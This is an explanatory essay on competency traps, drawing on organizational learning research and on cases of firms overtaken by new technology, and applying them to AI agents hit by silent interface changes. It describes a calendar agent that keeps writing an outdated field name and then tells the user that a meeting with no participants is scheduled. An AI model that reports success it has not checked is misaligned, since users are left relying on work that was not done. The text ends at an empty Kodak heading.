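# Competency Traps in Organizations as Evidence about AI Agents Facing Abrupt Change

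## What is a competency trap, and what would one look like in an AI agent?

A competency trap occurs when good results with an inferior procedure keep a learner from gaining enough experience with a better one. The term comes from research on organizations, where it helps explain why capable firms and offices keep using methods they would do better to drop. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, also reuse what has worked for them, and many now keep records of their earlier work. Those records may make them brittle when something in their surroundings changes abruptly.

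*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen to an agent that books meetings through a small calendar service. The agent first put the participants in a field called "attendees", as the service required, and the booking was correct. The researchers then renamed the field "guests" without announcing the change. With the next request, the agent received a current tool definition, the machine-readable description of what the service accepts, which listed "guests". The agent still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the call but ignored the unknown field, so it stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled. Without the earlier booking, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

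Silent failures like the one in the calendar case also occur in real services. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. The services returned an error for all 111 requests that broke a rule software could check. Of the 61 requests that broke a rule stated only in prose for human readers, 44 failed with no error. For example, one people-search service required company-size ranges in the form "51,200". When sent "51-200", it returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size filter. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because Li, Guo and colleagues have ties to Monid, the company whose platform carried the requests, and tested only vendors that Monid offers.

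### The trap and its neighbour, obsolescence

The definition of a competency trap goes back to Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988), a review of how organizations turn experience into routines. On their account, an organization learns which procedures to use while also getting better at the ones it uses. An office that favours one of two software systems builds up skill on it, so any later comparison measures the office's practice as well as the quality of the software. The office does better with the practised system, uses it more, and becomes more skilled with it. This is fine if the practised system also has more potential. If it doesn't, "favorable performance with an inferior procedure" keeps adding to the office's experience with that procedure, while its experience with the better one stays too limited to make that one worth using.

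Suppose an office processes 75 claims a day on its old system and could never get past 80. A new system would allow 120 after six months of practice, but only 40 in the first week. A manager who tries the new system for a week, compares 40 with 75 and goes back to the old one has measured correctly, but the 40 reflects the office's inexperience with the new system.

A competency trap requires only a better procedure that stays unpractised. It can form without a new competitor or regulation, while the old system works as well as it ever did. Levitt and March's examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine in motor vehicles. They thought the danger was greatest where newer procedures are better than older ones, because the accumulated experience is then with the worse procedure. They thought it was smaller where the difference in potential is large, because the status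 quo then seldom lasts. Learning speed has two opposite effects, which formal models of the trap make precise. A learner that settles quickly on one alternative runs more risk, but one that improves quickly within a new routine runs less.

Obsolescence is different from a competency trap. A good procedure becomes obsolete when it stops working because the service, market or law around it has changed. Until then, it may have been the best one available, and its user may have tried every alternative.

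By this test the calendar case starts out as obsolescence, because "attendees" was the correct field and there was no better one to practise. It comes to resemble a competency trap afterwards. The service went on acknowledging every call, so the old procedure still appeared to succeed, and the agent, having succeeded with it before, didn't act on the definition in front of it. An error message would have given the agent a reason to look again. After a silent change, the learner still gets favourable feedback on an inferior procedure, which is Levitt and March's condition, except that here the feedback is false.

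A pure competency trap in an agent would be less dramatic. An agent might have a saved script that books a weekly meeting through 52 separate calls, even though the service has always offered a single call for recurring events. The script works, so every run adds another success to the agent's record, and the agent never tries the single call. A test that checked only whether the meetings were in the calendar would give this agent full marks.

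### Agents, rewards and changing environments

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt while performing multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The core of such an agent is a model, now usually a large language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Other software connects the model to its tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network's weights as the numbers that represent the strength of its internal connections. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers in response to examples, but ordinary use of the trained model does not change them.

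In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model produces an output and receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model gets scores only for actions it takes, however good the alternatives would have been. This is why the idea of a competency trap carries over from organizations to AI agents.

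Exploration usually means trying uncertain alternatives to learn about them, and exploitation means using what already appears to work best. An agent that repeats the old calendar call is exploiting. Searching the documentation, or reading the stored event back to see whether it lists any attendees, serves the purpose of exploration. These checks take time and bring no benefit in a week when nothing has changed.

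Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey, supply a notation that keeps the remaining terms apart. At each step the agent chooses an action

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*),

where *Q* is the task, *o* is what the agent observes (including the part of its interaction history that it can see), *m* is whatever it retrieves from memory, and π, the policy, is the rule that turns these into an action. The environment then moves from its state *s* to a new state *s′* with probability Ψ(*s′* | *s*, *a*).

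A regime change is an abrupt, lasting change in Ψ, so that the same action in the same situation now has a different result. An overloaded server that drops one call in a thousand doesn't count, because Ψ already includes ordinary random variation. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. If an agent trained on English requests starts to receive Portuguese ones, that is a distribution shift but not a regime change, because the calendar still works as before. The renamed field is a regime change even though the users' requests haven't changed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, lists drifting tool interfaces and outdated knowledge in persistent memory among the main kinds of shift that agents face.

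### Where an agent keeps its history

Past experience can enter the formula for *a* through the weights, which fix π; through a memory that the agent keeps between tasks, which supplies *m*; or through the current conversation, which is part of *o*. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, similarly divides the memory of language models into weights, external storage and the context window, the limited text that a model can take in at once.

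Weights change slowly and at some expense. Developers update systems after release, often through further training, as Bengio and colleagues describe, but an agent's work between updates does not change its weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this use of "frozen" models to the cost and complexity of continual retraining. The memory an agent keeps between tasks consists of notes, records of past work and saved scripts. The conversation holds the current session's requests, calls and replies, which are lost when the session ends unless the agent or its software saves them.

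An agent with frozen weights can still form habits, because the same π will give a different action when *m* or *o* changes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran agents four times through 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, without changing the weights. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule into an external store, which it could search the next time. When told only whether it had succeeded or failed, the model Mistral Large reached 1.6 times the success rate of the same agent without the store. When the researchers also supplied the right answer after each failure, it reached 2.6 times that rate. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and repeating the same tasks is a very easy test of it. But success without the store stayed flat over the four rounds, so the improvement probably came from the store.

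The same process can entrench a habit. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes experience-following: the more closely a new request resembles one in the agent's records, the more closely the agent's output resembles the old output. This helps as long as the old output is still right.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a case where a correct belief became wrong. In one of the benchmark's puzzle games, the move that brings two markers together on the fourth level has the reverse effect on the fifth. Opus 5 carried the old direction into the fifth level in all three runs. It could not have learned from the fourth level's log that the belief was unreliable, because the belief was true on that level. In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote its script so that it had to supply the direction each time. In the third, it changed the stored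 value, so the script would be wrong again if the direction reversed again.

### Three claims and the novice comparison

The statement that experience makes a learner brittle can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

- *Performance falls after a change.* The evidence is a comparison of the learner with its own past. For agents this is the adaptation gap: the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate on the same tasks in the changed one.
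- *Experience slows relearning.* Here one has to follow learners with more and less experience over repeated attempts after the change, and compare how fast they improve.
- *Experience leaves the learner worse off than a novice.* This takes a novice comparison, in which an experienced learner and an inexperienced one face the same changed task.

A fall in performance is the easiest of these to find but the weakest evidence about the effect of experience. The change may have made the task harder for everybody, a learner that was excellent before has further to fall, and any learner without advance warning will do worse while it finds out what has happened. Suppose two agents both succeeded 95% of the time before a change. One drops to 60% on a task where novices manage 40%, and the other drops to 85% on a task where novices reach 98%. Ranking them by adaptation gap would make the first agent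 look worse, even though its experience still helps it and the second agent's experience does harm.

Slow relearning alone doesn't show that an agent is in a competency trap. After a change, an experienced agent might restart at 80% success and need twenty attempts to reach 90%, while a novice climbs from 10% to 90% in the same twenty attempts. The novice learns much faster but is never ahead of the experienced agent.

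*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) quantifies the novice comparison as forward transfer, which is success on task B after learning A and then B, minus success on B after learning B alone. In one test, in a simulated household, task A was to put an object somewhere and task B was to put a *clean* object somewhere. The model's weights stayed frozen and all the learning went into external memory. When that memory held raw logs of past attempts, agents with experience of A succeeded on 71% of the B tasks and agents without it on 80.5%, so the earlier experience lowered success by 9.5 percentage points. When the memory held short general lessons instead, the earlier experience raised success by 6.5 points.

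Whether the agents with the raw logs did well depends on which novice they are compared with. They did much better than an agent with no memory, which solved 54% of the B tasks, but worse than a learner with equal practice at B and no experience of A. The result is evidence of harm from experience, but it does not test regime change, because the task changed while the household worked as before.

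The comparison also works for weights. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks to control a simulated robot arm. With each of two standard reinforcement learning methods, networks trained from scratch learned a task called push-wall almost perfectly. Networks that had first learned a different task, sweep-into, failed completely at push-wall after the same amount of training on it. Comparing these networks with their own past performance could not have revealed the problem, because they had no earlier results on push-wall.

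How to get a novice version of an agent depends on where the agent's history is stored. If it is in the conversation, a new session is enough, and if it is in external memory, the agent can start with an empty store. If it is in the weights, a small network can be trained again from random weights. A language model with random weights can't read a request for a meeting, so the nearest thing to a novice is a copy saved before the training in question. Nobody can do the same with a firm, because a new company without the old one's history usually differs from it in many other ways.

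The office with the old claims system is in a competency trap, but in the first week it still beats any beginner on the new system, 75 claims to 40. It falls behind only once somebody else has practised the new system for months. After a silent regime change, however, the novice may be ahead on the first attempt.

When an experienced agent does clearly worse than a novice, the cause may not be a competency trap. Old records may have crowded more useful ones out of the agent's context, or long training may have damaged the network's capacity to learn. Calling the result a competency trap requires evidence that earlier success reduced the learner's contact with the better procedure. Researchers can look for this directly in an agent. Xu and colleagues, for instance, recorded whether each agent had searched the documentation before its first write.

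## How does learning from success lock a learner in?

In a competency trap, a learner gets better at a procedure by using it, which improves the results and leads the learner to use it more. This loop can concentrate experience on whichever procedure had an early advantage, even when nobody makes a mistake.

The link from use to skill has good evidence behind it. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft factories from the 1930s and the Second World War, where the labour cost of an airframe fell as the factory built more of them. The costs roughly followed

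*C*ₙ = *C*₁ *n*⁻ᵃ,

where *C*₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, *C*ₙ that of the *n*th, and *a* the speed of learning. With *a* = 0.32, for instance, every doubling of output cuts the cost by about a fifth. Curves of this form fit many other products reasonably well, although the speed of learning varies a lot between industries.

### A worked example with two procedures

Suppose that a procedure's payoff is its potential multiplied by the learner's competence at it, and that competence after *n* uses is

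*c*(*n*) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ.

A learner starts each procedure with a competence of 0.5, and each use closes a fifth of the remaining gap to full competence, which is 1. A procedure yields its potential multiplied by the learner's competence at it. The old procedure has a potential of 0.7, and after 20 uses it yields about 0.696. The new procedure has a potential of 0.9, but its first four uses yield only 0.45, 0.54, 0.612 and 0.670. It first yields more than the old one on the fifth use, at 0.716.

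A learner that gives up after four tries has measured correctly, like the manager of the claims office, but only a learner that persists to the fifth use finds out that the new procedure is better. By then it has lost about 0.51 in payoff, and it takes until the tenth use for its running total to overtake that of a learner that never switched. After that, its gain per use keeps growing, to nearly 0.2.

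How much persistence the learner needs depends on its history with the old procedure:

| Past uses of the old procedure | Payoff of the old procedure | First use of the new procedure that pays more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 1st (0.450) |
| 2 | 0.476 | 2nd (0.540) |
| 5 | 0.585 | 3rd (0.612) |
| 10 | 0.662 | 4th (0.670) |
| 20 | 0.696 | 5th (0.716) |

A novice at both procedures chooses correctly at the first comparison, but two uses of the old procedure are enough to reverse the ranking. In this example at least, a very long history with the old procedure is hardly more dangerous than a moderate one, because the old procedure can never yield more than 0.7. A fifth use of the new procedure would yield more than that, even after a thousand uses of the old one.

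If an abrupt change cuts the old procedure's potential from 0.7 to 0.5, the experienced learner's payoff drops to 0.497, which is still more than the 0.45 it would get from a first try of the new procedure. A single trial would mislead it again. A novice choosing between 0.25 and 0.45 picks the better procedure and is ahead of the experienced learner by its second use. The experienced learner has one advantage, which is that it can infer from the drop from 0.696 to 0.497 that something has happened.

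The example also shows why learning speed has the two opposite effects that Levitt and March describe. Faster improvement within a new routine shortens the period in which it looks worse. If each use closed half of the remaining gap instead of a fifth, the new procedure would yield 0.45, 0.675 and then 0.788, and would overtake the old one on its third use. But a learner that switches quickly between routines, moving all its work to whichever is ahead, would abandon the new procedure after a single result. At the original rate of improvement, a slower chooser that kept giving the new procedure one task in ten would reach its fifth use at the fiftieth task and see it overtake the old one.

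A learner who looked at the trend instead of the latest payoff could predict the final 0.9 if they knew the shape of the curve. The first three results rise by 0.09 and then by 0.072, and knowing that each gain is a fifth smaller than the last is enough to calculate the rest. But real results vary with luck, and an organization trying something new seldom knows the curve's shape in advance.

### Why success weakens the search for alternatives

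The loop explains why a learner does more of what it already does well. Success also removes reasons to look for alternatives. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes organizations that search harder when results fall short of a target and ease off when results meet it. A manager with a target of 0.65 would have no reason to try the new procedure, because the old one already yields 0.696.

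Levinthal and March also argue that learning at one level substitutes for learning at another, because getting better at the current procedure relieves the pressure to replace it. They give the example of a defence manufacturer that responds to a shrinking US military budget by selling the same products abroad. The adjustment is sensible, but it hides the larger problem from the people who set the company's strategy.

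The learner's own record becomes less informative as well. A competent learner mostly does things it is good at, so it experiences few failures and is likely to overestimate its chances at unfamiliar tasks. Rare events make this worse. Most people who work in nuclear safety never experience a major accident, so Levinthal and March expect them to overestimate how safe their plants are.

Levitt and March describe an extreme version, which they call superstitious learning. In very good times almost any routine leads to success, so an organization becomes committed to whichever routines it happens to be following. The calendar agent was in much the same position, because it received an acknowledgement after every call and so could not tell from the acknowledgements which call was right.

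Trying new procedures more often doesn't solve the problem by itself. A learner that gives each new procedure two tries before moving on to another new one will get results between 0.45 and 0.54 indefinitely, well below what the old procedure would have produced. Levinthal and March call this the failure trap, in which failure leads to change and change leads to more failure. It happens because most new ideas are bad, the good ones start poorly, and targets fall too slowly for modest results to count as success. Levinthal and March nevertheless think that organizations more often explore too little. In their view, a learner can escape a competency trap if its targets rise quickly or if it receives falsely favourable reports about the value of exploring.

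### How bad luck becomes a lasting belief

In the two-procedure example, the new procedure really is worse at first, but a learner can also reject a good option because of bad luck. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, illustrates this with restaurants. People return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a poor meal. A diner who stays away after an unusually poor meal never finds out that it was a fluke, while one who returns after an unusually good meal soon does. Learners therefore tend to correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

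Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They showed that any process that reproduces success, including competition between firms, is biased against risky and novel options. An organization can therefore look risk-averse when it has only repeated what worked. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a note in memory that a certain tool doesn't work, written after one server outage. The agent would then avoid the tool, so it wouldn't get the only evidence that could correct the note.

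Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a bad impression leads the learner to try an option fewer times rather than drop it completely. In one illustration, an option's results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more otherwise. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples. These estimates have a mean of −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59% of them are negative.

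A learner whose first two samples averaged +1 takes ten more, which average zero in expectation, so its expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner whose first two samples averaged −1 takes only one more, so its expected final estimate is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but a bad start shifts the final estimate four times as far. The bias is larger when results vary more, which is why risky options are underestimated most, and it shrinks as samples accumulate.

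Better statistics help only partly. Denrell also considered Bayesian learners, who start with a correct prior belief about how good such options tend to be and give small samples less weight. Their beliefs are right on average, but 53.4% of them end up thinking their option is worse than average, when only half of the options are. With noisier results, the share rises to 57.7%. The average belief is still right because the pessimists, who have seen less evidence, hold milder views than the optimists.

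Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, but also makes the learner more likely to stay with options that are poor and will remain so.

### When giving up is the rational choice

A learner can fall into the trap even if it allows for slow starts and explores substantially. In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) compared options with the same expected value, some of which start high and decline with practice while others start low and improve. They showed that even a rational learner that balances exploration and exploitation optimally comes to prefer the options that start high.

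They trace this to the same asymmetry in error correction. A learner that expects too much of an option that starts well keeps using it and sees it decline, but one that expects too little of an option that starts badly stops using it and never sees it improve. In an article for Warwick Business School, Denrell describes thousands of simulations that also included options that start badly and stay bad. When the learner decides, these may look just like the ones that would have improved.

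Extending the two-procedure example shows how such duds can make giving up sensible. Suppose that some new procedures improve as before while others always yield 0.45, and that results are so noisy that a learner needs five uses to tell which kind it has. Treat the old procedure's payoff as fixed at 0.696. Testing a dud then loses 5 × 0.246, or 1.23. With 20 tasks ahead, staying with a procedure that improves gains about 1.86 in total over the old one, so persisting is worthwhile on average only if at least 40% of weak starters improve. With 100 tasks ahead, the gain is about 18.2, and a share of about 6% is enough.

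Denrell concludes in the Warwick article that the competency trap is one "no firm should try to avoid", which goes further than the models do. A strategy is optimal only for a given horizon and given beliefs about how many weak starters improve, and in the example a longer horizon alone turns a bad bet into a good one. How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on whether the payoffs may change. Still, the result shows that staying with an inferior procedure doesn't prove that a learner learned badly. People writing the history of a failed firm with hindsight are especially prone to assuming that it does.

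### What happens when members learn only from one another

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modelled an organization whose members, unlike the learners discussed so far, have no direct contact with the results of their actions. Reality in the model has 30 dimensions, each with a true value of 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every dimension. The organization also has a code, a shared set of beliefs that represents its rules and procedures. The code starts at 0 on every dimension.

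In every period, members learn from the code and the code learns from members. Where a member disagrees with an opinion in the code, the member adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁. The code learns only from those members whose beliefs match reality on more dimensions than its own do. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code on some dimension, it changes with probability

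1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of them who disagree minus the number who don't. With *p*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, for instance, the probability is 87.5%.

Members and the organization's code become more alike until they agree on everything, including their errors, and learning then stops. March ran 80 simulations for each setting. When members learned quickly from the code, the organization ended up knowing less, because they gave up unusual but correct beliefs before these could enter the code. Results were best when members learned slowly and the code adapted quickly. A mixture of fast and slow members did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow members contributed most of the gain, but until beliefs converged the fast members got most of the benefit, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly.

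March then added turnover, giving every member a fixed chance in each period of being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs, who on average knew less than the person who had left. When members learned the code quickly, moderate turnover still improved the code, as measured after 20 periods, because recruits disagreed with it in many places and were sometimes right. When members learned slowly, the organization already had enough variety in beliefs, and turnover made the code worse.

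Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each dimension of reality a 2% chance of reversing in every period, or about three reversals in total every five periods. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level, fell to zero (no better than guessing), and then drifted at random. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving in every period, so that about five of the 50 left each time, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge.

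The collapse occurs because, once everybody agrees with the code, no member has more accurate beliefs for it to adopt. Reality keeps changing, and at a 2% reversal rate, a fixed set of beliefs loses half of its advantage over guessing about every 17 periods.

March's recruits know less than the veterans, so his result doesn't show that novices are better individually. They help the organization because they disagree with its code, and recruits who already resemble the code help much less. An individual does best as a veteran in an organization where other people come and go, which March thought would lead members to seek secure posts for themselves while denying them to others. The model also describes steady drift, with one belief after another going out of date, rather than a single abrupt change. The complete collapse depends on the organization having no contact with reality. An agent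 that receives an error message when its call fails is better placed than March's organization, but it loses that advantage when a change produces no error.

### How accurate forecasts can go with a poor choice

Learners can become locked in even if they record their results faithfully and reason about them perfectly. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper in *Strategy Science*, proves this for a market where every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a list of business models, a set of consequences it can record, and theories about which models lead to which consequences. In every period, it chooses the model with the highest forecast profit over a fixed planning horizon. It then sees the result of that choice, but not what another model would have earned, and updates the weight it gives to each theory.

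The paper's main theorem is that such a market eventually reaches an approximate *self-confirming equilibrium*, where every agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts match what it then observes to within any chosen margin. The match covers only the choices agents actually make. An agent's forecast for an untried business model can stay wrong forever, because the agent never sees anything that contradicts it.

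The paper illustrates this with two firms that can each produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. One time in ten, a random draw replaces the price with another of the six possible prices. Both firms start out associating low output with high prices. They expect a profit of 837 from producing 22.5 units, 778 from 30 and 534 from 45, so both produce 22.5. With experience, they learn very accurately what this choice earns, about 959 on average. Their estimate for 30 units stays at 778 because neither firm tries producing that amount.

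That figure is badly wrong, because a firm that alone raised its output to 30 units would earn about 1,080. Its rival would have no reason to respond, since the rival's profit would fall to about 810, which is still more than the 778 it expects from changing. Each agent therefore forgoes about 120 per period, even though its forecasts of its own results are almost perfect. The lock-in is bad for customers, who pay more, but it benefits the two firms together, since each would earn only about 882 if both produced 30 units.

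Good forecasts, then, are weak evidence that an agent has chosen well. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* suggests another sign of lock-in: first-time uses of a business model become rare while most of the available models are still untried. An observer could count these first uses for any agent that keeps a log. A firm that launches new products every year may still be locked in, because it may launch them all under the same business model.

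A human manager in the model can restart the learning by adding a new business model to the catalogue, but success reduces the incentive to do so. The expected gain has to cover the cost of the search, the disruption, and the current profits lost while the market settles again. A firm that earns more now loses more profit during that time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and five periods of relearning, a successful search costs the firm 41% of the current arrangement's value in lost profits. This probably overstates the deterrent, because the calculation assumes the firm earns nothing during those periods.

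The forecasts are accurate because the assumptions are generous. Each agent's set of theories includes the true one and gives it some weight from the start, the catalogues are finite, and the rule that turns choices into consequences never changes. Agents get locked in because they get feedback only on what they choose and try an alternative only when their forecasts favour it. An agent that occasionally tried 30 units, regardless of its forecast, would soon discover the error, though nobody could test a catalogue of billions this way.

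The paper draws the same conclusion for organizations run by people, so none of this is peculiar to AI. It proves its result for idealized learners and does not test any existing system. It also assumes that only humans can recognize that an option is missing from the catalogue, which is doubtful for agents that can search documentation, as the calendar agents could.

Because the rule never changes, the theorem doesn't cover a regime change, but its logic suggests which changes an agent would notice. If the business model in use starts to earn less, the forecasts fail and the agent has a reason to learn again. The agent's record looks the same as before if a change only makes an untried model better, or if it affects something the agent doesn't track. The calendar agent, for example, had a record of the service's acknowledgement, but not of who was on the stored guest list.

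## What went wrong inside firms that were overtaken?

When a new technology overtakes an established firm, or incumbent, management writers often blame inertia. They use the word both for firms that misunderstood the technology and for firms that understood it but had little to gain from adopting it. Some of the best-known examples are firms that adopted the technology early and still failed.

The term *core rigidities* has a similar problem. Dorothy Leonard-Barton introduced it in 1992 for strengths that hold a firm back when it needs to do something new. She located them in employees' skills, technical systems, management systems and values. Kim's *Why Successful Companies Fail* applies the term to IBM's mainframes and Digital Equipment's minicomputers, both of which lost ground to the personal computer. The term fits both firms, but it doesn't show whether their managers misjudged the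 personal computer or preferred the profits they already had.

One way to separate these causes is to ask whether the firm would have acted differently if it had known what its successful rivals knew. If so, it failed to learn something. If not, its incentives or circumstances explain why it was overtaken, and it was not in a competency trap.

### Photolithography: knowing the parts but not the machine

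Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected costs and revenues for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technology hardly changed in that time, but each new generation of machines had a new leader:

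| Generation of aligner | Leading firm | Its share of sales | Its share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | under 1% |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanning | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First stepper | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Second stepper | Nikon | 70% | – |

The shares are based on cumulative sales up to 1986, when the second stepper was still new. In nearly every case, the old leader had invested heavily in the next generation.

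Henderson and Clark explain this by distinguishing knowledge of a product's parts (component knowledge) from knowledge of how the parts work together (architectural knowledge). Once an industry settles on a design, engineers stop reconsidering the architecture and concentrate on better parts, and their knowledge of the architecture turns into habits. At a company that makes room fans, for example, the motor and blade designers meet every week because their parts affect each other. The people who design the controls ask about the motor's power and ignore what it is made of. Anyone who wants a quieter fan starts with the motor and the housing.

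Such habits save time and keep working after everyone has forgotten the reasons for them. One carmaker's traditional methods for designing engine hoods had always worked with the older, heavier steel, although nobody knew quite why. When it used them to design a hood in a new, lighter steel, the hood vibrated with the engine in tests.

An architectural innovation keeps the main parts but changes how they work together. Engineers can easily miss it because the new product looks familiar. The clearest example of a firm that missed one is Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. A contact aligner presses a patterned mask against the wafer, which can damage the mask, whereas a proximity aligner holds the mask a small distance away. Both have a mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, it only has to separate the two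 while the operator lines them up, so its precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold an exact, even gap during exposure, and how well it does so depends on the rest of the machine.

Kasper offered a proximity mode as early as 1973, using a slightly modified version of its old mechanism. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onwards had this mode, but customers rarely used it. When they complained about its accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in wafer processing, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon released a much better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper judged it by the criteria for contact aligners and called it a copy of Kasper's own machine. The team overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism because they did not consider that part important. Kasper's sales fell steadily, and it left the industry in 1981.

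Kasper knew the parts well, had tried the new approach before Canon succeeded with it, and stood to gain from making it work. If Kasper had known what Canon knew, it would very probably have acted differently. Its success with contact aligners had also steered its effort away from the mechanism that most needed work, which brings the case close to a strict competency trap. But Kasper's approach had been right for contact aligners, so the trouble began as obsolescence, and Kasper then misread the bad results it got. It also struggled with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and turnover among its top managers.

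GCA at first called Nikon's stepper a copy. Even after GCA took the machine seriously, the company struggled to match it because it had organized its engineers by component, and few of them were responsible for how the components interacted. Perkin-Elmer's engineers accurately forecast the progress of individual components but didn't see how improvements in lenses and light-sensitive coatings would combine to favour steppers.

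Incumbents in these histories may simply have had weaker reasons to pursue the new machines. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tested this explanation with data from the same industry. Economists call an innovation radical if it makes the old products uncompetitive, whereas organization theorists call it radical if it makes a firm's existing knowledge less useful. An innovation can be radical in only the second sense, in which case an incumbent has good reason to invest in it but may do so badly. Henderson found that incumbents invested more than entrants in incremental innovation, as economic theory predicts, but that their research was significantly less productive than entrants' when they tried to exploit radical innovation.

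This is the closest these cases come to a comparison with novices, and it suggests that the incumbents' experience did some harm. But two of the entrants, Canon and Nikon, already had experience making cameras and lenses, which may explain part of the difference. Henderson and Clark also chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of incumbents in trouble, so it can't show how common such trouble is.

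### Polaroid: new skills under an old business model

Kasper's engineers misjudged a machine, but at Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras, engineers developed the new technology and senior managers misjudged how the company could earn money from it. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses Polaroid to show how managers' understanding of the world directs a firm's search, and so shapes which capabilities it develops.

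Polaroid started work on electronic imaging early. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, it began developing its own medical imaging technology in 1986, and the project, called Helios, led to a laser printer for hospitals. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, a collector's history, dates the prototype of Polaroid's professional digital camera to 1992. Polaroid designed the camera's image sensor itself, and the camera won a European press association's award for the best digital product of 1996. But Polaroid didn't announce the camera until March 1996, a delay that Digitalkameramuseum attributes to management and "several other reasons".

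Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind* describes a disagreement inside Polaroid. The digital imaging group believed that digital cameras were the future of photography, but senior managers were committed to the model that had made the company rich, in which cameras mainly served to sell film. The managers won, and the group had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001.

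The managers' views did change somewhat. In 1998 an Intel press release described a forthcoming Polaroid camera for people who wanted pictures on a computer "rather than hard copy prints". By then other companies had been selling digital cameras to consumers for several years.

Kim writes that Polaroid's success with film kept it from aggressively developing digital imaging. This claim doesn't distinguish the technology, which Polaroid had, from the business, which it was slow to build. A competency trap could explain only the slowness in business, because decades of good results from film may have kept Polaroid from learning to sell a camera that used none. This explanation is uncertain, partly because the managers were also protecting a real source of profit, and a manager who believes that film is essential behaves much like one who merely wants to keep selling it. A competency trap also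 requires a better procedure within the firm's reach, and it is not clear that Polaroid could have made good profits from digital cameras, since Kodak sold many more of them and struggled to do so.

### Disk drives: following customers and protecting profits

Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) describes incumbents that fail while listening carefully to their customers. His main example is the hard disk drive industry. New, smaller drives at first held less data than established customers wanted, but they suited new, smaller kinds of computer. Established drive makers often had the skill to build them, and some had working prototypes. But their best customers didn't want smaller drives, so the firms invested in improving their existing ones. As Kim summarizes the argument, the new products looked like small, low-margin opportunities until they had improved enough to take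 over the main market, and by then entrants were ahead.

These firms understood what their customers wanted but misjudged how quickly the smaller drives would improve and how large the new markets would become. They ended up with too little experience of a product that later won, which resembles a competency trap. But the larger drive was the better product for their existing customers, so selling it was not an inferior procedure at the time. Even a manager who foresaw the improvement and the new markets might have struggled to get funding for a product that no major customer had asked for.

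Incumbents can also hold back a new product because it would take sales from an old one. Suppose a firm expects to earn 100 from its old product. A new product would cost 50 to develop and earn 120, but it would end sales of the old one. The incumbent would spend 50 to gain 20, so it declines. An entrant with no old product would gain the full 120 for the same 50.

Declining to invest makes sense for the incumbent only while nobody else is about to develop the product. If a rival is certain to develop it and would cut the old product's earnings to 30, the incumbent gains 90 by moving first and keeping the rival out, so the investment is worth making. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) treats protecting old sales and preempting rivals as opposing forces on disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998, along with any cost differences between incumbents and entrants. The delay that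 Christensen attributes to customers could therefore come partly from protecting old sales. In the example, the incumbent that declines has the same information as the entrant that invests, so more learning would not change its decision. This cause has no obvious counterpart in an AI agent that has no old profits to protect.

### Kodak: one collapse, several explanations

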